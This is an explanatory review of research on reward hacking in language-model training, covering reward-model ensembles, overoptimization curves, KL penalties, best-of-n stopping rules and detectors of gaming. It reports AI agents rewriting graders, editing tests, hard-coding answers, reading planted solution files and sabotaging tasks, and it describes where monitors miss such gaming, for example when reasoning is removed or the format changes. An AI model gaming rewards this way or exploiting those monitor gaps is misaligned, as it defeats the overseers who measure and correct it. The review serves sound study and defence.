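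*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly states the underlying assumption that the expected size of the proxy's error is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. This assumption is useful only if the function is small when uncertainty is small. Otherwise, a confident ensemble could be badly wrong. The assumption fails in this useful form under the shared-error model, because the ensemble's members can agree perfectly on a response they all overrate.

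Singha's method combines disagreement among an agent's own value estimates with disagreement among simulated raters. In a grid with three rewarding traps, it cut trap visits over 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274. The agent's average reward was only 1.2, although reaching the real goal was worth 10, so it may have avoided the traps without often reaching the goal. The experiment doesn't show whether real raters disagree where a reward is misleading.

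*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) makes the stronger assumption that the reward model's errors are normally distributed, average zero and are independent across responses. This rules out a general preference for long answers. The paper's method penalizes a policy more for changing the probability of responses on which the ensemble disagrees.

They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with an ordinary penalty, using an ensemble of ten reward models. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward. It scored 29% of the policies trained with the ordinary penalty below the base policy, compared with 5% of those trained with this method. Average scores were about the same for both groups, so the benefit was more consistent results, as one would expect from a method that removes individual errors.

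Uncertainty also matters in direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives the example of two actions, one with a slightly higher but much more uncertain estimated reward. The ordinary method treats the estimates as exact, and the paper adds a preference for the safer choice.

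Other methods don't rely on disagreement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses whose internal features in the reward model are far from those of the base policy's responses. This could catch a response that is unlike the training data even if every member of an ensemble would overrate it. However, the method relies on its own bound on the reward model's error, and it could also penalize a response that is unusual but very good.

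In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train a reward model with several parallel components and then merge them into one. In their tests, the merged model generally did better than ensembles of four separate reward models, although the true reward, again judged by a larger reward model, still fell somewhat after its peak. The merged model gives only one score, so developers save computing power but have no disagreement to monitor.

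### How informative are alarms and silence?

Suppose 20% of training runs game the reward model, and half of those exploit errors that all reward models in the ensemble share. Disagreement sets off an alarm in 80% of runs that exploit individual errors and in 5% of all other runs. An alarm raises the chance that a run is gaming the reward model from 20% to 68%. Without an alarm, the chance falls only to 13%, because most of the gaming runs that go undetected exploit shared errors. If all gaming runs exploited individual errors instead, the chance without an alarm would fall to 5%.

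High disagreement is most informative when the reward models were trained separately, their scores are on the same scale, and training doesn't penalize disagreement. It is best compared with the models' disagreement on the base policy's responses to the same prompts. Even then, someone has to read the responses, because the models may disagree when the policy has found a good kind of answer that their training data didn't include.

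When reward models share an error, their agreement is not evidence against gaming, because they are just as likely to agree whether or not the policy is exploiting that error. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on school maths problems, with the reward depending on how confidently an evaluator answered "Yes" when asked if the solution was correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose and later collapsed while the reward kept rising. Averaging the judgements of four language models from different families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy learned to produce formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Using the lowest score instead of the average might have helped if one evaluator still gave this reasoning a low score, but they didn't report testing that.

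### Making errors less alike

Reducing the correlation between members' errors can help far more than adding members. Five members with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, while a hundred with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than 2. This comparison assumes that the size of each member's error stays the same. Adding random noise to every member would lower the correlation and increase disagreement, but it would make the average worse.

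Using different pretraining seeds is one way to make errors less alike. Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will differ. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading language models from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent judges. By the formula for the effective number of members, that implies an average correlation of about 0.44. Models from different companies may still learn from similar text and human preferences.

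Varying the source of the judgements would probably help more. Some reward models could learn from different groups of raters, or from raters given different instructions, such as to ignore length and formatting. Where possible, developers can add checks that don't depend on anyone's impression of an answer, such as running code or comparing a result with a known solution.

Even a few such checks can help. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the right answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. The policy's formulaic reasoning no longer earned a consistent reward, because the evaluator could detect wrong answers on some problems.

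To find errors that ensemble members share, developers who can collect only a few true reward labels need to label some responses that every member scores highly, especially ones that have become much more common during training. Labels for responses on which the members disagree also help, but they correct individual errors, which averaging already reduces.

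## How strongly can a reward model be optimized, and can the turning point be seen?

Whether developers use one reward model or an ensemble, they have to decide how hard to optimize it. The true reward falls if they go too far, but stopping too early misses some of the possible improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found simple formulas that describe this rise and fall well. But fitting the formulas requires labels that stand in for the true reward, and the proxy score alone doesn't show where the true reward peaks.

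### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues needed more measurements than they could afford to collect from human raters, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This *gold reward model* compared 100,000 pairs of responses and always preferred the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons, optimized language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

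Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's gold score to zero. The gold score then follows

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. Both depend on the optimization method and the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher.

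The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b · d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gold score of a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b), the peak's location, as the highest score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b · ln d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gold score of b · d.

As an example, suppose the gold score for best-of-n has invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.2. The proxy score follows the same formula, with invented coefficients a = 1.2 and b = 0.02, because Gao and colleagues found a much smaller b for proxy scores than for gold scores. The KL divergence is given by the standard best-of-n formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n.

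| n | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.21 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.87 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.60 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.04 | 1.02 |

The gold score peaks at n = 1,400 samples, but the peak is very flat. The score reaches 94% of its maximum at 100 samples and returns to zero only at about 200 billion.

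Reinforcement learning can go much further. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.79. The peak's location is very sensitive to the coefficients. If b were 0.35, it would be at 41 nats. Still, a developer who wrongly used 0.35 for b and trained to 41 nats would lose only 8% of the highest gold score, as long as the curve kept its smooth shape.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it accurately predicted gold scores beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and only then collected data up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning also extrapolated well, but it can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

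Gao and colleagues warn against relying on these curves for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. A smooth curve also wouldn't predict the sudden transitions that Pan and colleagues saw in their traffic task.

### Why the proxy score doesn't show the peak

In the table, the proxy score rises with every row, with no change at n = 1,400, where the gold score peaks. If the gold score's b were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the gold score would still be rising at a million samples, but the proxy column would be the same. Someone who sees only the proxy scores therefore can't tell when to stop, which is the same problem as with the two possible true rewards.

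The proxy curve bends slightly, but a developer has no reliable baseline for judging whether a bend is unusual. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the curve, and their fits systematically underestimated how high the proxy score would go with more optimization.

Training loss isn't a much better sign of gaming. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping runs early on a shared training platform. A rule that stopped a run when its loss levelled off caught only 38% of the runs that were gaming the reward and also stopped 25% of the healthy ones, because this happens at a similar stage in both. If half of all runs were gaming, only 61% of the runs it stopped would be. A rule that used an outside evaluation stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were gaming.

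The same comparison included rules that stopped every run at a fixed fraction of its planned length. These rules would look best to a developer who considered only computing time, because they saved the most, but they stopped 64.5% of the healthy runs.

To locate the peak, developers therefore need gold or human labels for outputs from several points in the run, or a curve fitted to earlier runs that had such labels. Reusing a fitted curve requires less new labeling. Since a and b changed smoothly with proxy size, developers could measure the curve for small proxies and extrapolate to a larger one. The trend with training data size was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and training four times on the same comparisons didn't help.

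A curve from earlier runs is only useful if the new run resembles them. Changing the optimization method is enough to change the formula.

### What KL divergence measures

Gao and colleagues found that the same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization in different methods, so one safe limit does not work for all of them. Reinforcement learning needed a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also began to fall at a higher KL divergence. Without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

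KL divergence counts every change to the policy, including changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. A language model could switch from British to American spelling and greatly increase its KL divergence without becoming any better or worse, but a small change that exploits a weakness in the reward model might do great damage. The gold scores for the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

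The standard formula for best-of-n can also overstate how far the policy moved. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely responses to a prompt, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.7 nats, because no response can more than double in probability, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

#### The KL penalty as early stopping

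Developers usually add a KL penalty hoping it will keep the policy close to the base policy and also direct it to better responses. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty only kept the policy close. Runs with different penalty weights had the same gold score whenever they had the same KL divergence. A larger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping it early.

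The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. This made the proxy more misleading, so Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning experiments. They caution that the result may depend heavily on training settings.

If a penalty works like early stopping, choosing its weight amounts to choosing a stopping point, but the weight doesn't show whether that point is before or after the peak. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compares early stopping with a KL penalty on Llama2-7B, a small open model. GPT-4 judged the results better when training stopped once the paper's detector flagged hacking than when it used the penalty. This fits the idea that a penalty restricts the policy throughout training, even while further optimization still helps.

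### When even a small divergence is dangerous

A limit on KL divergence protects the true reward only if large errors in the reward model are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Whether the limit works depends on the upper tail of X under the base policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of values above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution.

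#### Heavy-tailed errors

Suppose the base policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Errors above t then average 1.5t. A new policy raises the total probability of these errors to 10/t and otherwise behaves like the base policy.

| Error threshold t | Base probability | New probability | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
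| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

The proxy reward rises by the same amount in every row, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The errors become rarer, but they also become large enough to compensate. In the last row, 999,999 out of a million responses are the same as before, so the true reward has hardly changed. If the proxy reward were normally distributed, a KL divergence of K could raise its average by at most √(2K) standard deviations. For the second row, that limit would be only 0.07 standard deviations.

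Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, however small the permitted divergence and however large the desired proxy reward. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The policy may end up no better than the base policy despite an enormous proxy reward, which need not be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

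#### Light-tailed errors

With light-tailed errors, the KL penalty can work well if the errors are also independent of the true reward. The formula for the best policy under a penalty β multiplies each response's base probability by

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

The second factor favours responses with large errors, but if X is independent of V, it favours good and bad responses equally. The policy therefore gains as much true reward as it would from training on the true reward with the same β. This requires the average of exp(X/β) to be finite, which it always is for normal errors. Selecting for error still uses up part of the KL divergence, which is half of it if V and X are normal with the same variance.

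Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, lowering the penalty can then raise the true reward without limit. The proof requires the errors to be independent of the true reward; an average error of zero at every level of true reward isn't enough. In their counterexample, the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right but makes large, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses that the model overrates, and the true reward of the selected responses falls back to average.

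#### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but text written by a language model is the more relevant case.

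Random samples give little information about extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence they found scored only about 2.6 points above Llama's average, and Llama would almost never write it. It would be a very inefficient way for a policy to exploit the reward model, because using it for 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average score by 0.03.

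These results suggest that both models' errors were light-tailed. They don't rule out rare, large errors that the sampling and search missed, and they leave open whether the errors are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Responses with large errors may also be bad in ways the reward model doesn't detect.

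Gao and colleagues give a similar explanation. If independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, just more slowly. They attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. One of their examples is a proxy that overvalues long answers.

To see how heavy tails can affect training, Kwa and colleagues added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus to a proxy reward, based on how often a response used the word "the". They adjusted the KL penalty during training to aim for a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with a few too many uses of "the". Later it repeated the word constantly, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Capping the rewards would have prevented this. A cap seems sensible for most reward models, though it can cause problems where extreme outcomes matter,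 such as profits and losses in stock trading.

### How many samples should best-of-n draw?

Best-of-n is easier to study than reinforcement learning because the policy doesn't change. Developers can collect one large pool of responses and use it to work out the result for every n up to the size of the pool.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank each prompt's responses by proxy score and let Q(u) be the average true reward at percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

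∫ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n · uⁿ⁻¹ gives more weight to the top percentiles as n grows. With n = 64, about half the chosen responses come from the top 1%. Best-of-n can therefore get worse only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that responses with higher scores are worse on average than those with slightly lower ones. If Q has a single peak, developers can stop at the first n where one more sample no longer helps, because the true reward won't rise again at larger n.

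The shape of Q near the top depends on the reward model's errors. For a true reward with an upper limit, Gui and colleagues derive what happens as n grows without bound:

| Errors | True reward of the chosen response |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of the true reward | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Exponential tails, independent of the true reward | Levels off above the base policy's average |
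| Heavy-tailed, independent of the true reward | Returns to the base policy's average |
| Normal, but largest for bad responses | Can end below the base policy's average |

#### Why a rising curve doesn't justify a larger n

If the worst errors are confined to the top 0.01% of scores, they can change the average result by at most 1% of the reward range at n = 100, but by up to 63% at n = 10,000. A developer who tested only up to n = 100 would almost certainly miss the problem.

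Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can establish that true reward keeps rising for n larger than the pool. One of their simulations used an error distribution that, in theory, must eventually bring true reward back to the average, but true reward was still rising at n = 512, the largest n they tried. A small pool will also usually miss exploits that the base policy rarely produces.

#### What labelled pools show

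Gui and colleagues measured how often real reward models have this problem, using public data with 32 responses per prompt and known correct answers. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, for 65 model-task pairs. In six pairs, all on the same Python programming task, the top eighth of responses by score were less accurate than the average response.

Drawing more samples usually lowered accuracy in these cases. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With Starling-7B, accuracy was highest with a single response (n = 1), which doesn't use the reward model, and had fallen by 16.5 points at n = 32.

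They then chose a limit on n using half of the data and tested it on the other half. On the six problem pairs, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with n = 32. A softer method, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, did about as well.

Ordinary ranking accuracy was nearly as good as the new measure at predicting where a limit would help, so accuracy tests are more useful here than their poor record in reinforcement learning might suggest. A measure that used only the spread of the top scores, without labels, did worse than guessing.

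*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives an equation for the best n directly. This equation too requires the true reward at each percentile of the proxy score.

#### A rule that needs no labels

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, propose a stopping rule that uses only proxy scores. They consider problems with right and wrong answers and assume that each group's scores are normally distributed. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, small samples favour the right answers and large samples the wrong ones. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

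n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

In this case, the errors are larger for bad responses. This doesn't contradict the first row of the table above, because independent errors would give the two groups the same spread.

The turning point is extremely sensitive to the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores. Suppose the average scores of right and wrong answers are one point apart and right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.4, the turning point is at n = 23. At 1.3 it is at n = 259, and at 1.2 it is at about n = 268,000. A standard deviation estimated from 32 scores is typically off by about 13%, which is enough to move from one of these cases to the next.

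Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the scores of the responses drawn so far and treat the one with the higher average as the scores of correct responses. They stop sampling once the number of responses passes the estimated turning point, but always draw at least 32. They tested this rule with reward models near the top of RewardBench 2, using 10,000 responses for each problem. With RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the reward model for which accuracy declined most often, the rule improved accuracy where best-of-n would otherwise have declined. It didn't help where accuracy kept rising.

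The rule works without labels because it assumes that right answers score higher on average. Yano and colleagues argue that this is usually true of a well-trained reward model. But if a reward model consistently scores one kind of wrong answer above the right ones, the rule would treat those wrong answers as correct.

### Have newer models changed the picture?

Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the approach in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know how far developers can optimize a proxy given the number of comparisons, M, used to train it.

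They prove that if the responses' true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy within a KL divergence of K can't gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Up to a point, more KL divergence allows a larger gain. Beyond that point the comparisons don't contain enough information to support one. The proof is a ceiling on the gain, so it doesn't predict how far the true reward will fall if training continues.

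The ceiling suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify at most 2.3 extra nats, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-n. But we can't calculate the starting budget from this ceiling, because nobody knows p for a real language model.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The highest gold score rose in line with the square root of ln M, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. They had to use the gold reward model to find each highest score.

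#### Judges that write out their verdicts

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied language models that act as reward models by picking the better of two stories. Some of these judges answered immediately, while others reasoned first. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained on votes on Reddit stories. Raychev et al. trained policies by online direct preference optimization, in which the judge compares new pairs of stories from the current policy.

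The policies' ratings use the Elo scale from chess, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. Across eight matched settings, policies trained with immediate judges ended an average of 60 points below their peak, and those trained with reasoning judges ended an average of 130 points below. The reasoning judges were more accurate on ordinary tests, but policies trained with them reached a lower peak in seven of the eight settings.

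The timing of the evaluation could reverse a comparison. A policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 803 points, then fell to 501 by step 460. Another policy, trained with the same judge before the judge's special training, finished at 542. Comparing only the final policies would suggest that the special training had not helped, although it led to the higher peak.

Gao and colleagues had found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In this experiment, larger policies peaked earlier with reasoning judges. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The results may be compatible, because these peaks are given in training steps rather than KL divergence. The difference in steps still matters a great deal to a developer who decides in advance how many steps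 to run.

Less regularization generally gave better results. With an immediate judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the highest gold rating from 357 to 1,122. The stronger penalty had therefore stopped the policy well before further optimization ceased to help. A cautious setting taken from one experiment may reduce performance in another.

The gold ratings warrant some caution because a policy can game the gold judge too, in which case the true peak comes before the measured one. In one setting, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to compare stories from the two kinds of policy at their peaks, it preferred those from policies trained with immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference.

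#### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also move the peak by collecting new comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues calculate from their formula that the gold score would rise by b · d · ln k if developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and trained a new proxy for each. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, three rounds would raise the gold score from 1.8 to 3.8.

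That is probably optimistic. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model and found that overoptimization decreased as the proxies improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original base policy was the most reliable method, though it gave the policy less room to improve.

### Choosing a stopping point

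Theory can narrow the choice of optimization strength. It supports capping reward scores, keeping n no larger than the largest tested pool, and raising the KL budget only slowly as the number of comparisons grows. The angle-based stopping rule and the χ² bound can guarantee an improvement without locating the peak, but they too need true reward labels. None of these results gives the best number of training steps for a particular reward model and policy.

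Finding that number requires measurements during the run, and fewer labels are needed the further the policy has gone past the peak. In the reinforcement learning example with its peak at 20 nats, the gold score falls by 0.13 between 20 and 40 nats. If the scores of responses have a standard deviation of 1, developers would need about 450 labelled responses from each of the two policies for the fall to be twice its standard error. By 60 nats the fall is 0.39, and about 50 responses from each policy are enough.

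Developers will therefore usually recognize the peak only after training has passed it. They can go back to an earlier checkpoint if they saved one, but late recognition is a more serious problem if the policy is already in use or can cause harm during training. In those cases, they have to stop while the measured true reward is still rising and give up some improvement.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured score also makes the result look better than it is. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the top scorer will look about 0.09 better than it is by luck. Gui and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing the limit on one half of their data and testing it on the other. Developers can do the same with a fresh set of prompts, preferably labelled by people or another source that didn't help to train the reward model.

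## What do detectors tested against known gaming show?

People can label only a small share of a training run's outputs, so developers want a detector that checks every trajectory automatically. Some detectors use transcripts, and others use a model's internal activations or gradients. All of them add someone's judgement of what counts as gaming, which the proxy score lacks. Measuring how well they work requires trajectories that testers already know do or don't involve gaming.

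### Where the known answers come from

Testers can plant the exploit themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* adds a mock file system to text-based games. The designers hide a puzzle's solution in a file or leave a bug in the game's source code, and a fixed rule records whether an agent reads the file or exploits the bug. In two-player games, an agent can also read or edit its opponent's instructions. With a fixed rule, nobody has to interpret the transcript, but any reading of the hidden file counts as gaming, even by an agent that was just looking around. The rule also can't catch exploits that nobody planted.

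Twelve models used a planted exploit in 17.2% of trajectories on average. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. It varied even more by exploit, from 3.8% for editing the opponent's instructions to 34.8% for the bug. In a separate experiment, forbidding hacking made it less common but didn't stop it. These figures measure how often the agents used exploits, but researchers could use the same labels to grade a detector.

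*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* labels responses to maths and coding tasks by swapping hints. For maths, the experimenters hid the right answer in the prompt as a problem ID, then replaced it with a wrong one. A response counts as honest if it is right with either hint, and as gaming if it is right only with the correct hint. This method also counts a model as gaming if it could have solved the problem but followed the wrong hint. For a third task, multiple-choice logic questions, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer, so a lucky guess counts as gaming.

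Language model judges are more reliable when the gaming is visible. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents opportunities to hard-code answers or edit the tests, and compared several detection methods with human review. A language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added very little. Gaming that relies on hidden hints is harder for a judge to detect. In the gradient fingerprint experiments, GPT-5.3 inspected samples from a group of code solutions and called at least 94% of them honest, whereas the hint-swapping test put the honest share at 55 to 59%.

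Many test sets contain gaming that researchers asked for, possibly because it is hard to get otherwise. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models learned to hack very slowly or not at all in many variations of reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Gaming on request may look different from gaming that a model learns by itself.

### Reading transcripts

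*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets into one benchmark and uses six of them to test language models as detectors. It defines gaming as satisfying an evaluation without doing the intended task. Examples range from filling a recommendation letter with superlatives to rewriting the code that grades an answer. The models read each transcript and estimated the probability that it contained gaming.

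Quan and colleagues scored the detectors by *area under the curve* (AUC), the ranking measure Pan and colleagues also used. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Across 5,021 trajectories, the AUC ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. When a probability of 50% or more counted as an alarm, GPT-5 Nano flagged 35% of clean trajectories and Qwen 3.5 Flash flagged 3.5%.

Four of the stronger models did worse on MALT and TRACE, two datasets of agents using tools over many turns. Their accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower than on the other datasets, and the share of gaming they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in length, format and type of gaming.

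The labels also differ in how they were checked. Of the six, only MALT and TRACE have labels verified by people, and they supply 19% of the trajectories. A fixed rule supplied the labels for another 7%. The labels for the remaining three quarters were either verified by a language model or not verified at all. Some of the high scores may therefore reflect agreement between language models, and the drop on MALT and TRACE may partly reflect better labels.

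*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* uses a much smaller model, with 14 million parameters, to turn each trajectory into a point on a sphere. Training places two trajectories close together if they match on whether the agent earned a reward, whether it did so through an exploit, and whether someone had told it to hack. A simple classifier then separates the points. A trajectory counts as gaming only if the agent earned the reward through an exploit. When set to flag 5% of clean trajectories, the detector caught 83% of gamed ones.

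Every agent in the gamed trajectories had been told to hack. Many of the clean trajectories also came from agents with this instruction, so the detector couldn't succeed just by recognizing it. However, a language model had rewritten the agents' messages in the gamed trajectories to remove references to the instruction, and the dataset's description mentions no such rewriting for the clean ones. The detector may partly have learned to recognize the rewriter's style.

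Without the agents' written reasoning, the detector caught only 8.5% of gaming at the same false-alarm rate. A second version, trained without the reasoning, caught 23%. Language model judges on the same dataset depended less on the reasoning, catching 62% with it and 44% without it.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* also found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. In RH-Detect, however, removing the reasoning lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUC from 0.977 to 0.950 on a subset of the data, but raised a smaller Qwen model's from 0.779 to 0.849. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes include an explicit written rationale, so a monitor that looked only for such rationales would miss the other 28%.

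### Reading gradients

The gradient fingerprint method is meant to detect gaming that the text doesn't reveal. It calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given response more likely. It does this only for small add-on components in five layers, and compresses the result to 1,024 numbers. An algorithm then sorts the responses into two groups. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the gaming.

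*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* reports F1 scores, which combine the share of gaming that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Its method scored around 80% on the logic and coding tasks, and the method from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* scored around 60%. Qwen2.5 language models used as judges scored about 40% on logic and 10% on code, though a stronger judge might narrow the gap.

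The score fell once gaming made up more than 90% of responses, because the sorting algorithm tends to make groups of similar size. This could also be a problem when gaming is very rare.

### Gaming that the detector hasn't seen

A detector's score is less useful if it applies only to exploits like those in its training data. Quan and colleagues checked for this limit by training a small Qwen model on five of six datasets at a time and testing it on the one left out.

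| Dataset left out of training | Main kinds of gaming | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | Rewriting the checker | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| MALT | Deception, mostly sabotage | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | Exploiting tests and the environment | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Jozdien | Hard-coded answers, padding | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski | Copying the answer key | 0.977 | 0.982 |
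| School of Reward Hacks | Padding, manipulating metrics | 0.869 | 0.729 |

Under the benchmark's categories, leaving Countdown-Code out of training removed every example of rewriting the checker, and leaving out MALT removed every example of deception. The detector still improved on both datasets. It got worse on School of Reward Hacks, even though its training data included examples of the same two broad categories from the Jozdien dataset. Training on a category was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement.

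Changing the format reduced detection performance more. A detector trained on free-form transcripts reached an AUC of 0.997 on new transcripts but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing. A detector trained on multiple-choice questions reached 0.999 on that format but 0.492 on transcripts.

The other two detectors have had less demanding tests. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* used separate tasks for training and testing, but the data for both came from the same three agent models, and the paper didn't hold out any kind of exploit for testing. The gradient fingerprint method sorts each dataset afresh, so it doesn't need to transfer in the same way, but someone has to inspect new examples each time.

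### How many alarms are right?

A detector with known error rates can still give mostly false alarms if gaming is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 trajectories involve gaming. A detector that catches 83% of gaming and flags 5% of clean trajectories raises 83 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 14% of its alarms are correct. If 20% of the trajectories involve gaming, it raises 1,660 correct alarms and 400 false ones, so about 81% are correct.

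The table also shows the results for the same detector without the agents' reasoning, when it catches 8.5%.

| Share of trajectories with gaming | Alarms that are right, with reasoning | Alarms that are right, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 2% |
| 5% | 47% | 8% |
| 20% | 81% | 30% |
| 50% | 94% | 63% |

About half the trajectories in RH-Detect involve gaming, so its accuracy figures apply to conditions like those in the last row. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest accuracy, 93.4%, and flagged 2.2% of clean trajectories. These figures imply that it caught about 89% of the gaming. If only 1% of trajectories involved gaming, 29% of Gemini's alarms would be right, and a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

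An alarm that is right 14% of the time can still be useful. Reading the 578 flagged trajectories would find 83 cases of gaming, while reading 578 random ones would find about six. Automatically stopping a run or punishing a model after each alarm would be much harder to justify.

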